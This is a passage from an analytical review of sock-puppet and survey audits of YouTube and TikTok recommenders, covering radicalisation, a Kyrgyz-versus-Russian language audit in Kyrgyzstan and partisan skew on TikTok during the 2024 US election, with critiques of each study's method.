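The same team also tested how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a user's viewing changes. Bots watched a far-right user's videos and then switched to a moderate user's. Within about 30 videos, the sidebar looked like any moderate viewer's. The homepage changed more slowly, with a few far-right videos still appearing after 90 moderate ones, and the change took longer for bots with a longer far-right history.

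This is the strongest design in the dispute, but the control bot doesn't show what people would watch on a YouTube without recommendations. The real users had the sidebar and homepage, and may have found some of their videos there. If a sidebar has 29 cooking videos and one far-right video, and a user always picks the far-right one, a bot that chooses at random will nearly always get cooking. The far-right viewing will then count as the user's preference. That is partly fair, since the user chose the video, but without the recommender they might never have come across it. So the experiment measures what happens when people leave their choices entirely to YouTube, and the effect of removing the recommender could be different.

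The study also has practical limits. The bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and the panel covered only desktop computers. The researchers gave each video the score of its channel and dropped the 20 per cent of videos that had no score. The most partisan group, where the effect was clearest, had 17 histories.

### Counterfactual metrics

Akpinar, Liu and colleagues (2022) set out the general logic behind this kind of test in *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*. They write a recommendation as A(D, τ), where A is the algorithm, D is the data from all users that trained it, and τ is the individual user's information. A feed full of dog videos may come from a narrow algorithm or from a user who ignores everything except dogs. To tell these apart, the auditor has to change D or τ and see what A recommends.

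They define two measures on this basis. Reachability is the highest probability with which a user can get a particular item recommended by changing at most B entries in their own history:

reachability of item k = max over allowed histories w of P(the system recommends k, given w)

If someone looking for a new kind of job edits their profile and searches repeatedly but still sees no suitable vacancies, reachability is low and the user has little control. Stability measures how far one user's recommendations can shift when up to B other users change their behaviour or leave the dataset. If a few other users can greatly change someone's feed, the system is easy to manipulate.

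Outsiders can study only part of this on YouTube. They can vary τ by giving bots different histories, as Hosseinmardi and colleagues did, but they can't retrain YouTube's models on different data, so they can't measure stability in this sense.

### What people saw in their own browsers

Bots also can't show how many real people face the situation an experiment creates. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) combined browser data with a survey of 1,181 Americans in 2020. Viewing of "alternative" and extremist channels was heavily concentrated in a small group who already scored high on racial and gender resentment. They often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites. People who didn't subscribe rarely saw or followed recommendations for such videos.

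In the published version, Chen et al. (2023) point out that earlier researchers had ignored subscriptions, even though these are a sign of what users want and strongly affect what YouTube recommends. A sock puppet that watches 100 right-wing videos without subscribing to anything is an odd sort of enthusiast. (Hosseinmardi and colleagues did have their 17 most partisan accounts subscribe to three channels each, and the results hardly changed.)

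The pattern fits YouTube's stated policy of recommending borderline videos only to a channel's subscribers. But nobody collected the same data before the policy began, so there is no proof that the policy caused the pattern. Chen and colleagues conclude that the platform still plays a key part in bringing such material to its dedicated audience.

### Why the answers differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Haroon and colleagues measured how closely the slant of homepage recommendations followed the slant of the training videos. A slope of 0 would mean that training made no difference, and a slope of 1 that the recommendations matched it perfectly. The slope was 0.58 for the first recommendation and 0.36 for the first eight. Because these slopes are above 0, the recommender favours videos that agree with the user, but because they are below 1, its recommendations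 are more moderate than the videos the account had been watching. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found a similar moderating effect, so the two teams' data are compatible on this point even though their headline conclusions conflict.

The measures of partisanship differ too. Hosseinmardi and colleagues scored channels of every kind and set the average at zero, so a bot that drifts from far-right commentary to cooking counts as having moved to the centre. Haroon and colleagues could score a video only if the people who shared it on Twitter followed more than 12 partisan figures, which favours videos that politically engaged people discuss. A recommender that mostly suggested non-political videos would therefore look moderate on the first measure, while many of its suggestions would have no score on the second.

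In *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024) tested how the choice of audit method affects the results. They trained accounts on 32 videos, either obscure ones from fringe forums or popular ones on the same topics. Each account then opened a single starting video, either obscure or popular, and followed recommendations for ten steps. They ran matching accounts side by side to subtract the differences that appear even between identical accounts.

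The starting video had more influence on the popularity of later recommendations than the 32 training videos did. Switching it from obscure to popular changed the average number of views by 1.5 to 2.9 million, compared with 0.8 to 1.8 million for switching the whole training set. Recommendations averaged 13.7 million views at the first step and 6 million at the tenth, where they also came from a narrower range of channels. In Haroon and colleagues' study, the share of problematic channels doubled over the first ten steps. If trails tend to lead towards less popular videos anyway, some of that rise may have little to do with politics.

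Chandio and colleagues also discuss two studies that reached opposite conclusions. Haroon and colleagues concluded that YouTube's recommender has a right-wing bias, partly because accounts trained on an even mix of left and right received mostly right-leaning homepages. Ibrahim and colleagues (2023), in *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, used 360 bots, each with its own new Google account, and concluded that it leans left. Chandio and colleagues suggest three differences in method that might explain the disagreement: whether the bots were logged in, how much of each video they watched, and which videos they started from.

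Chandio and colleagues' own results count against two of these. They found no significant difference between logged-in accounts and browsers that only kept YouTube's cookies, or between accounts that watched 10, 25, 50 or 100 per cent of each video. That leaves the starting videos as the most likely of the three. Logging in may still matter, though. Hosseinmardi and colleagues reported that logged-out browsing behaved differently in their trial runs, and Chandio and colleagues compared only four sets of recommendations of each kind, so they could have missed a modest effect.

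Bots also behave in ways that no person does. Haroon and colleagues used accounts that always took the next suggestion, and they say their results show what would happen if users did the same. Chandio and colleagues cite a 2023 simulation in which a user who blindly followed suggestions saw more and more niche content, while one who chose videos by expected enjoyment saw less. In that model, at least, using an unrealistic bot would lead researchers to the wrong conclusion about the direction of the effect.

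Finally, YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 and reported large falls in the viewing of borderline videos. Nobody had independently verified those reports, which was one reason Nyhan and his co-authors began their study, according to Dartmouth's *(Mis)Information Overload*. Tufekci and Roose wrote about the recommender as it was before most of the later tests. Hosseinmardi and colleagues say their findings apply only after 2019, because nobody outside YouTube can recreate the earlier system. Tufekci may therefore have been right about YouTube in 2018, but outside researchers can no longer check.

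The evidence for 2020 to 2023 suggests that YouTube followed a norm of resemblance, recommending videos like those a person had already watched. It doesn't support the claim that YouTube favoured extreme videos for their own sake. The homepage bases its recommendations on a fairly long viewing history, and the sidebar mostly on the current video or the last few. Resemblance is enough for people with extreme tastes to keep getting extreme recommendations, even when the mix is milder than what they would pick for themselves.

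The reason the mix is milder is less clear. It could be the borderline policy, or that most of YouTube isn't political. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that the recommender had no consistent effect on popularity, which counts against the simple explanation that it pulls everyone towards popular videos.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer work mostly addresses related questions instead of repeating these audits. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) tests whether slanted recommendations change people's minds, which bots can't show. The researchers built their own recommenders from real YouTube recommendations. After each video, participants chose the next from four options. In one version, three of the four shared the perspective of the video they had just seen, and in the other the options were evenly split. People watched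 up to five videos in one session. The effects on their political attitudes were limited, although a single session is weak evidence about the effects of years of viewing.

*From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) again uses accounts without a history. Its bots opened the French "National News" section in a browser with no cookies, picked a video at random and let autoplay choose the next four, recording up to 20 recommendations at each step. The data come from the 2022 French presidential campaign, so the study describes an older recommender than its publication date suggests. The objection to Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' map also applies here, but less strongly, because a news section has many casual visitors.

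*Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) questions an assumption behind all the trained accounts, that YouTube's recommendations depend only on what a user watches on YouTube. Sock puppets in six groups watch one sports video and then read news articles on other websites, with each group assigned a different political or misinformation category. The researchers compare the puppets' YouTube homepages before and after. If reading elsewhere changes the homepage, then accounts trained only on YouTube videos have lacked some of the data the recommender uses for real people.

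### When users say no

YouTube users can object to a recommendation in several ways. Testing these shows how much weight the system gives to users' stated preferences when they conflict with past behaviour.

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, ran such a test in August 2022. Their sock puppets first "stained" an account by watching 40 videos on one of four topics: the Alt-right, militant atheism, the American political left or the American political right. Each then tried to "scrub" the topic away by repeatedly using a single method. Some watched neutral news. Others disliked the old videos or deleted them from the watch history. The rest responded to new recommendations on the homepage by opening and disliking them, or by clicking "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel". A comparison group only refreshed the page.

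On the homepage, the "Not interested" button worked best. It significantly reduced recommendations on all four topics and removed 88 per cent of them on average. So the homepage does respond to an explicit objection, at least when a user keeps repeating it and never goes back to the topic. In the sidebar beside a playing video, neither staining nor scrubbing, even with the button, had much effect, as one would expect if the sidebar depends mainly on the current video.

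An earlier experiment by the Mozilla Foundation had less favourable results. As Liu and colleagues describe it, volunteers installed a browser extension with a "Stop Recommending" button, which secretly pressed one of YouTube's own controls, assigned at random. "Don't recommend channel" did best at preventing similar suggestions, but participants generally thought the controls ineffective. Unlike the bots, some volunteers may have kept watching videos like the ones they had rejected. If that explains the difference in results, YouTube's controls work until the user's own viewing contradicts them, but neither experiment tested this directly.

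Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube, 44 per cent of whom didn't know that the "Not interested" button existed. Most of those who did know had used it to get rid of unwanted recommendations, and they rated its effectiveness 3.42 out of 5, lower than the rating for "Don't recommend channel".

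## YouTube in Kyrgyzstan: whose content the recommender favours

The audits of political radicalisation began with a worry that American journalists and academics made famous. Parents in Kyrgyzstan, a Central Asian country of about 7 million people that was under Russian control until 1991, worry instead that YouTube is leading their children to speak Russian rather than Kyrgyz. *Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the recommender favours Russian-language videos over Kyrgyz ones.

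### How families shaped the question

The idea for the audit came from fieldwork in Bishkek, the capital, where researchers spent about eight months with 15 ethnic Kyrgyz families and their 46 children. Of 74 videos they saw children watching, 70 were in Russian. Children quoted these videos in conversation, and some were ashamed of how they spoke Kyrgyz. Parents tried to intervene, with little success. One family blocked popular Russian bloggers, and the children switched to videos in English. According to WIRED's *This Indigenous Language Survived Russian Occupation. Can It Survive YouTube?* (2026), one mother paid her internet bill a day late every month to get a day without YouTube.

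The fieldwork couldn't show whether the children sought out Russian videos or YouTube promoted them. Parents wanted to know which it was and what they could do about it. The researchers worked out their questions in conversations with the families and with Kyrgyz research assistants, an approach they call community-informed auditing. They tested the homepage, search and browsing because that was how the children found videos. They also tested what happens when a parent and child share a device, since many of the families shared phones and televisions.

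### Bots in a city and a village

The team ran automated Firefox browsers on computers inside Kyrgyzstan. Each browser listed Kyrgyz as its preferred language, started without a history and ran only once. The browsers collected suggestions from the homepage, the search results, the sidebar and autoplay.

For the homepage test, 232 browsers in Bishkek and 232 in Kochkor, a village 200 km away, recorded the first six videos YouTube offered. In the region around Kochkor, only 0.06 per cent of people are native Russian speakers, compared with 23.2 per cent in Bishkek.

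For the search test, the researchers took 144 popular search terms from Google Trends, 59 of which Google classed as children's interests. They entered each term in its original form, in Russian and in Kyrgyz, which made 432 searches, and recorded the top ten results.

In the browsing test, each browser first watched ten videos to imitate a child or an adult who preferred Kyrgyz or Russian. It then took eight random steps, following a recommendation or returning to the homepage each time. The researchers analysed between 41 and 47 runs for each of the four profiles.

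Students in Bishkek who knew Kyrgyz, Russian and English then labelled the language of 10,741 different videos by hand. No public software could transcribe spoken Kyrgyz, and titles were unreliable, partly because YouTube translates the titles of popular English videos into Russian. Two students judged each video separately and a third settled disagreements. Agreement was high, at 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Most of the disputes the researchers checked were borderline cases, such as a *Tom and Jerry* cartoon with an English title card and no speech.

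### What the browsers found

On the homepage, new visitors in Bishkek got about as many Kyrgyz videos as Russian ones. In Kochkor, Russian videos were slightly more common, though the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Neither language's share differed significantly between the two places, so the homepage didn't reflect the language spoken around Kochkor.

Search results were most often in the language of the query, whether Kyrgyz or Russian. Of the children's search terms, 71 per cent were originally in Russian, compared with 31 per cent of the adults', so the children's own searches produced mostly Russian videos.

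Another 52 terms, including "Minecraft" and "Harry Potter", look the same in both languages. The odds of a Russian result for these terms were 4.81 times the odds of a Kyrgyz one. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20 per cent of the results were in Kyrgyz, a ratio of 4.81 would mean about 55 per cent were in Russian.) The browsers' preference for Kyrgyz evidently wasn't enough to make Kyrgyz results more likely than Russian ones when the search term was ambiguous.

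Escher and colleagues also report that children's topics brought up more Russian and far fewer Kyrgyz videos than adults' topics did, even with equal numbers of searches in each language. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the gap may come largely from what each group looks for. The children's list includes "Russian fairy tales", "Baba Yaga" and several versions of "Masha and the Bear", a Russian cartoon, while the adults' list includes "Kyrgyz film", "songs in Kyrgyz" and "karaoke in Kyrgyz". A search for "Russian fairy tales" isn't neutral even when it is translated into Kyrgyz.

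In the browsing test, browsers that imitated Kyrgyz-speaking adults kept getting mostly Kyrgyz videos through all eight steps, and those that imitated Russian-speaking children kept getting Russian ones. Browsers that imitated Kyrgyz-speaking children were offered more Kyrgyz videos than any other kind at the first step, but by the eighth, English videos and videos without words each outnumbered Kyrgyz ones.

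Escher and colleagues conclude that children who search or browse will encounter "more Russian than Kyrgyz content", even after signalling a preference for Kyrgyz. The tests they report for this profile don't establish that, because they show English and wordless videos overtaking Kyrgyz ones but no such result for Russian. The researchers also say that the Kyrgyz-speaking child got fewer Kyrgyz videos than a new visitor, but this compares a browsing session with a homepage from a separate experiment. The browsing figures combine homepage, sidebar and autoplay suggestions, so they don't show which of these offered fewer Kyrgyz videos.

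Few of the Russian-language videos seem to come from Kyrgyz creators, since only 2.7 per cent showed anyone whom the students perceived as ethnically Kyrgyz. (WIRED gave this as the share for all the videos in the study, which was actually about 13 per cent.)

### What parents can do

Some of the remedies the researchers tested came from families, and one of these, sharing a device, worked well. A browser that played ten Kyrgyz videos for adults before the child's ten got more Kyrgyz recommendations at every step than one that played only the child's videos, even when the child's videos were in Russian. Many of the most frequent suggestions on devices shared by Kyrgyz speakers were films in Kyrgyz, which a six-year-old may not want to watch.

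Spelling also affected the results. Kyrgyz has three letters that Russian lacks, and they are harder to type on the local keyboard, so people often substitute similar Russian letters. For 25 terms, these substitutions led to about one fewer Kyrgyz result in ten and about one more Russian result. Escher and colleagues therefore recommend using the full Kyrgyz alphabet, as well as translating children's searches into Kyrgyz and exchanging playlists.

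Most of these remedies need an adult nearby, which is also why limits on screen time had failed in many of the families. As much as a fifth of the population was working abroad in 2022. The researchers therefore want YouTube to add a language filter and to favour Kyrgyz results for ambiguous searches made in Kyrgyzstan. They were trying to arrange a meeting with YouTube's parental controls team when WIRED wrote about the study. YouTube didn't respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

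### Why Kyrgyz videos lose out

Escher and colleagues say their results show YouTube amplifying Russian content, but they use three baselines without choosing between them: an equal split between the languages, the languages people speak locally, and the language a viewer has been watching. The homepage in Bishkek is consistent with an equal split, but the homepage in Kochkor does not match the languages people speak there. A skew relative to any of these baselines could have at least four explanations.

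One possible explanation for the mostly Russian recommendations is that YouTube has fewer Kyrgyz videos to offer. The researchers reply that two channels alone, a state-sponsored one and UNICEF's, hold more than 1,300 hours of children's videos in Kyrgyz, enough for an hour a day for over three years. YouTube therefore didn't run out of Kyrgyz videos, but their relative supply could still matter. If there were 50 suitable Russian videos for every Kyrgyz one, a system indifferent to language would still recommend mostly Russian ones.

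The researchers also argue that if supply determined what YouTube recommends, English would dominate, since it is the most common language of uploads. But a recommender might first narrow the choice to videos watched in the region, which would remove much of the English material and leave plenty of Russian. English also did overtake Kyrgyz for the Kyrgyz-speaking child.

Settling the question would require measuring the supply of videos in Kyrgyz. McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman, in *One Platform, Four Languages*, drew a large random sample of YouTube videos to compare those in English, Spanish, Hindi and Russian. A similar sample for Kyrgyz would provide the missing baseline, although it would be little help in judging the videos' quality. Tengrinews' *It's not school that raises them, but TikTok* reports that a member of parliament in neighbouring Kazakhstan has complained of a shortage of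 high-quality digital content for children in Kazakh.

YouTube may also fail to recognise Kyrgyz. The best evidence is the spelling test, which changed the letters in each query but not its meaning. The effect was too small to explain the whole pattern, and it can't explain the browsing results, because the browsers typed nothing in that part of the study. YouTube might also misidentify the language of the videos themselves, but the browsers that imitated Kyrgyz-speaking adults stayed among Kyrgyz videos, so the system connects these videos somehow, perhaps just because the same people watch them. The data therefore rule out a complete failure to recognise Kyrgyz, but not a partial one that affects children's videos more.

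A third possibility is that the recommender favours popular videos. Russian-language videos can draw viewers from many countries, so a system that learns from engagement would tend to rank them highly. Russian is also in demand within Kyrgyzstan. Azattyk's *Балдар орусча сүйлөп, эне тилин унута баштады* ("Children are speaking Russian and have begun to forget their mother tongue") reports that 40 per cent of new first-graders entered Russian-language classes, and that Russian-language schools remain in high demand in Bishkek and other large cities. If YouTube measures popularity across the whole country, Bishkek and Kochkor would get similar homepages, as they did in the audit. The audit does not rule out this explanation. Testing it would require comparing Kyrgyz and Russian videos on the same subject with similar numbers of views, and Escher and colleagues leave the role of popularity to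 future work.

Finally, the recommender might be designed to favour Russian. The results are evidence against a general penalty on Kyrgyz, which would also have affected the adults' recommendations and the Kyrgyz searches. A narrower rule for children's videos is still possible, but a preference for Russian wouldn't explain why the Kyrgyz-speaking child ended up with English and wordless videos. A better explanation might be that the recommender matches children's videos by audience age and gives less weight to language, but this is a guess that the audit didn't test.

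Popularity and audience age would both count as norms, but different from "Russian before Kyrgyz", even if they had the same effect on a child in Bishkek. Escher and colleagues say that a technical explanation wouldn't justify that effect, and parents have good reason to agree. But the right remedy depends on the explanation. If Kyrgyz videos are scarce, somebody has to make more of them. If YouTube can't reliably recognise spoken Kyrgyz, a language filter won't work until YouTube fixes that.

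The results may also be out of date. The only collection date in the paper is May 2023, for the search terms. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits of TikTok and found that their results reproduced poorly and were valid only for a short time.

### Whose norm an audit tests

Researchers have to choose which norm to test before they collect any data, and in this study the parents strongly influenced that choice. Their children, many of whom preferred Russian, might have chosen to test whether YouTube finds the videos they want. Adults do not all want the same thing either. Most believe that Russian is essential for getting on in life, and some middle-class parents speak mainly Russian to their children, which makes it hard to say how much YouTube has contributed to the change in language. The researchers recruited the 15 families through their personal networks,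 so the families may not be typical even of Bishkek.

An auditor could also test the recommender against the company's own statements. On its blog, YouTube presents itself as a place where Indigenous creators preserve their traditions and language. The company would have some reason to accept a test based on that statement, but YouTube would then be choosing the norm.

Asking local people at least reduces the risk of testing for the wrong thing. Escher and colleagues repeated their audit in Algeria, a former French colony, and expected to find French-language videos, but YouTube mostly recommended recitations of the Quran. Without knowing what worried Algerians, the researchers couldn't interpret the result. In Ethiopia, according to *AutoLike* (2025), Nigatu and colleagues combined interviews with sock puppets to study how YouTube can recommend sexual content to people searching for something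 harmless, such as a television show. *The Piggyback Trick*, by Ukrainian journalists at Texty, collected recommendations from 205 volunteers and looked for propaganda and misinformation. Russian-language videos could raise concerns in both Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan, but an audit for propaganda would not have flagged most of the cartoons that troubled parents in Bishkek.

Such studies are rare. *WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) reviewed 176 audits of online platforms published by the end of 2024. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. The table shows the five most common countries and platforms and the four most common languages. An audit can count towards more than one entry.

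| Country | Audits | Language | Audits | Platform | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 | English | 132 | Google Search | 67 |
| Germany | 24 | German | 15 | YouTube | 31 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | Russian | 9 | Bing | 16 |
| France | 8 | French | 7 | Twitter/X | 14 |
| Russia | 7 | | | Facebook | 13 |

Only five audits examined TikTok. Five used Mandarin Chinese and none used Hindi, although each language has more than 600 million speakers. Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan appear once each. Kyrgyzstan isn't listed, though it may be among the 191 countries covered by one study of a single social media platform. Urman and colleagues searched in English and in one database, so they could have missed some local work, but they found no more audits when they searched in six other languages.

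They point out that identical software will give different results in different countries because it has different material to choose from. A finding about American politics on YouTube therefore may not hold elsewhere. The researchers are also unevenly spread across countries. More than half of the audits had an author at an American institution, and none had an author at a Russian one. Seven audits covered Russia, but only one focused on it.

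## TikTok in the 2024 US election: partisan skew measured with automated accounts

TikTok is easier to audit than YouTube in one respect. It opens on the For You feed, which plays one recommended video after another. The feed has no sidebar where a viewer could pick the one far-right video among 29 cooking videos, so auditors don't have to separate the effect of that choice from the recommender's effect.

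Users influence their feed through how long they watch, what they like and whom they follow. In a test with automated accounts, known as sock puppets, the researcher controls all of that. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* to test whether the recommender treated Democratic and Republican viewers alike. Congress was then debating whether to ban TikTok unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it, as they recall in *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*.

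### Twenty-one phones a week

Every week from the end of April to early November 2024, the team created 21 accounts, each on its own Android phone and posing as a user in their early twenties. Nine accounts first watched videos that supported the Democrats and nine watched videos that supported the Republicans, with equal numbers in New York, Texas and Georgia. The other three, all in Georgia, went to the feed without this training.

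TikTok infers a user's location from the phone's GPS and internet address, so the researchers faked both. They routed each phone's traffic through their own servers rather than a commercial service, which TikTok might have recognised. At the end of the week they wiped the phones and started again.

The training videos came from channels that posted mostly about politics and consistently backed one party. The researchers paired Democratic and Republican channels with similar numbers of followers and likes, so that one side's training wouldn't be stronger just because its channels were more popular. Each account watched up to 50 recent videos from each of eight channels, for a minute per video, and was then inactive for a day. For the next six days it watched ten recommended videos an hour, for up to ten seconds each, whatever they were about.

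The team attempted 567 runs and kept 323, which produced 284,093 recommendations. The rest failed, for instance because phones lost their connection or TikTok suspended the accounts. The researchers had planned to exclude any account that watched fewer than 500 videos, but lowered the threshold to 150.

The main analysis covers only the recommendations that had an English transcript, about a quarter of the total. Three language models labeled each video as political or not and, if it was political, as for or against either party. Students checked these labels on 500 transcripts. They also watched a sample of videos without transcripts. A smaller share of these were political, but the political ones were divided between the parties in about the same way as those with transcripts.

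Ibrahim and colleagues counted every anti-Democratic video as Republican-aligned, a weakness that the students' checks could not reveal. A video in which a left-wing activist attacked Joe Biden for supporting Israel would therefore count as Republican-aligned, and as material from the other side if it reached a Democratic account. It is unclear how often this happened, but it matters because anti-Democratic videos account for much of the result.

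### Measuring skew

Ibrahim and colleagues gave each account's feed a score:

score = share of political videos that are Republican-aligned − share that are Democratic-aligned

The score runs from −1 to +1. The article defines the skew as the average score of the Republican accounts minus that of the Democratic accounts, but the researchers can't have calculated it this way. By that definition, a system that personalised both feeds equally, giving Republican accounts a score of +0.4 and Democratic accounts −0.4, would have a "Republican skew" of 0.8.

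Adding the two scores makes more sense. The even-handed system then gets 0, and a system with scores of +0.5 and −0.3 gets +0.2. The article's own results fit this version. Republican accounts received 11.8 percentage points more material from their own side than Democratic accounts did (the abstract says 11.5), and Democratic accounts received 7.5 points more from the opposing side. When the scores are added, the skew is the sum of these two gaps:

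0.118 + 0.075 = 0.193

That matches the researchers' reported skew of roughly 0.2. In the baseline, therefore, a Republican's feed would look like a Democrat's with the parties swapped. This baseline is reasonable for an election, but it assumes that the two parties' supporters and video makers also mirror each other.

The skew favoured Republicans in all three states. Both groups of accounts received more material from their own side as the election approached, while the skew stayed fairly stable. Most of the difference in opposing material came from attacks:

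| Opposing material | Democratic accounts | Republican accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Videos praising the other party | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| Videos attacking the account's own party | 14.2% | 5.8% |

The opposing videos shown to Democratic accounts clustered around immigration, crime and foreign policy. For Republican accounts, the main subject was abortion.

These comparisons are less certain than the large number of recommendations suggests, because videos in one account's feed are not independent of each other and a few very popular channels can dominate many feeds. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) gives an example from an earlier study of videos about Israel and Gaza. Pro-Palestinian videos averaged nearly five times as many views because of a handful of hits, but their median was lower. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the skew was concentrated among Republican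 channels with a large reach. Their regressions allow for similarity within each account and week, but the simpler tests behind the table do not.

The researchers also surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that their feeds had shifted towards their own party. This only weakly supports the audit, because the questions covered the 12 months from March 2024. That period included Donald Trump's victory and return to office, which would have brought more pro-Trump videos to almost any feed.

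### Preference, engagement or supply

A skew towards Republicans could come from TikTok favouring one party, from a system that ranks by engagement, or from differences in the videos available. Ibrahim and colleagues focused mainly on testing the engagement explanation.

For each week, the researchers drew random samples from the videos that the accounts had seen so far. In one model, videos with more likes were more likely to be selected. Other models used plays, comments, shares or the channel's followers, and some favoured recent videos. The paper gives the number of models as 39 in the methods section and 48 in the main text. The real skew was larger than every model predicted, and many of the models leaned Democratic. So TikTok probably wouldn't have produced this result just by promoting whatever was popular.

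But TikTok can rank by engagement without ranking by popularity, because a recommender predicts each user's own reaction. Suppose an anti-Democratic video and an anti-Republican one have the same number of likes, but 40 per cent of Democratic viewers watch the attack on their party to the end, perhaps out of anger, and only 20 per cent of Republican viewers finish the attack on theirs. (These percentages are invented, because TikTok doesn't publish the real ones.) A system that rewards watch time will then show Democrats more attacks on their own party than it shows Republicans. The models can't detect such a difference in viewers' reactions.

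The researchers checked the comments for evidence that Democrats engaged more with the other side than Republicans did. Democrats' comments were less common under Republican videos (8.5 per cent) than Republicans' comments were under Democratic videos (12.9 per cent), but the difference was not statistically significant. This counts against the theory, although comments don't capture the many people who watch to the end without commenting.

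Ibrahim and colleagues also calculated that the largest Republican advantage in public engagement would have to be 9.4 times as big to explain the skew. This figure helps assess the public counts, but it puts no limit on how much watch time might differ between the two groups.

Other research partly supports the engagement explanation. *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election* (2025) analysed 51,680 political videos and found that toxic and partisan ones consistently attracted more engagement. Videos about immigration drew particularly high toxicity and attention, and immigration was also prominent in the attacks that reached Democratic accounts. In Ibrahim and colleagues' data, attack videos had more total views and likes than supportive ones, but about the same engagement per view.

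The controls do less to rule out a difference in supply. The random samples came from videos that TikTok had already recommended to the accounts, so they don't show what else was available. If Republican creators made far more attack videos than Democratic creators did, a recommender that ignored party could still produce a skew. Researchers would need a random sample of political videos on TikTok to test this. The audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan lacked a similar sample of Kyrgyz videos. Ibrahim and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether supply, the platform's rules or something else caused the skew.

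The training may also have contributed. Eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to officeholders, while the Republican ones belonged more often to independent creators. TikTok may treat people who watch members of Congress as people who follow the news, and might show them more of both parties. It may have treated the Republican accounts more like fans of conservative commentators. That difference alone could give Democratic accounts more opposing material. *How candidates evoke identity and issues on TikTok* (2025), which used about 200 sock puppets, offers a hint of this. TikTok seemed to recommend campaign posts to every group because they were popular, but the groups that followed more news channels saw more of them. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance in their channels and say readers should keep it in mind.

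That leaves a political preference, which would be the most direct kind of norm. A boost for all Republican material, the simplest version, fits the results poorly because it should have increased praise for Republicans as well as attacks on Democrats, yet Democratic accounts saw hardly more praise for the other side than Republican accounts did. TikTok could have boosted particular channels or topics instead. Untrained accounts would be the best place to look for such a boost, since it should appear in their feeds too, but the team could run only three a week, in one state, without raising the risk of detection. The researchers don't claim to have found a deliberate preference.

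The audit therefore gives good evidence that TikTok treated new accounts trained in this way unequally, but only weak evidence about why. The preprint was called *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), but the published version has a more cautious title, which refers only to "partisan content skews in TikTok".

### How long a TikTok finding lasts

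Several attempts to repeat audits of TikTok have failed. In *Auditing TikTok's Recommender System with Sock Puppets*, Aarne (2022) tried to reproduce a 2021 Wall Street Journal investigation in which bots had quickly ended up in very narrow feeds. His accounts, which he ran in a Finnish context, received little or no personalisation. Between the two audits, TikTok had announced that it was diversifying its recommendations and testing ways to avoid long runs of similar videos on subjects such as sadness or extreme dieting. Aarne thinks the company probably changed the recommender in response to the newspaper, which would mean that the first audit helped make its own findings out of date. But the newspaper never published its full method, so differences between the two sets of bots may also have contributed to the different results.

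*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* describes a more thorough attempt, in which researchers spent about nine person-months trying to repeat two academic audits. One team's published code was incomplete, and the other's was no longer available. One of the original studies used bots that were supposed to follow a sporting event, which had long since ended. The website's layout had also changed, and it changed several more times while the researchers were working.

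A new version of the audit, run in early 2025, produced different results. The earlier audits had found that following a creator affected the feed most, and that watching a video mattered about as much as liking it. In the new audit, watching had the strongest effect, especially when a bot played a video four times.

This looks like a change in TikTok's norms, from favoring what users deliberately endorse to favoring what holds their attention. Aarne had worried about such a norm because people hardly decide to linger on a video, and lingering may reveal little about what they would want on reflection. But the researchers later used European data protection law to request TikTok's records of their bots, and although the viewing histories were almost complete, most of the likes and follows were missing. The same was true of ordinary accounts that used only the website. TikTok may have ignored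 the likes because it never registered them, in which case the finding is about the website and not the recommender's norms.

The results also depended on the measure of personalisation. The researchers expected it to lead to more obscure videos, and the average popularity of recommendations fell by 67 per cent across the accounts that either liked videos or followed creators at random, compared with 18 per cent for their controls. A measure based on shared hashtags gave almost the opposite impression, because the feeds of the accounts that liked at random became more similar to those of the controls.

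Small differences in a bot's script can matter just as much. For *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), researchers added active searches after passively watching randomly chosen partisan videos about the election failed to produce meaningful political personalisation. Ibrahim and colleagues' accounts only watched videos, yet their feeds became more partisan. The videos those accounts watched came from a small set of channels, which may have given TikTok a clearer signal.

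Ibrahim and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using the phone app and not relying on likes. They also trained new accounts every week for six months, so a single update or news event can't easily explain the whole result. But their fixed viewing times could have affected the two parties differently. A minute is two full viewings of a 30-second clip and a third of a three-minute speech, so if one party's channels posted shorter videos, its accounts may have seemed more interested. The article describes checks on the training videos' subjects, partisanship, wording and comments, but not their length.

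Bot detection limits all such work. In the 2025 audit, TikTok banned five accounts towards the end and 15 more afterwards, and it banned accounts in Italy so quickly that the researchers had to abandon the audit there. TikTok's detection improved after 11 November 2024, which ended Ibrahim and colleagues' study just after the election. Bans are easy to spot, but researchers may never notice if TikTok suspects an account and shows it a different feed without banning it.

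*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) describes a newer method that reduces one source of error by cloning accounts in the mobile app, so that several copies share the same initial history. Researchers can then try a different feed control, such as the "Not Interested" button, on each copy. Ibrahim and colleagues' accounts used no such controls, so their results can't show whether a Democrat who objected to the attacks could have stopped seeing them.

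### Software that learns which actions work

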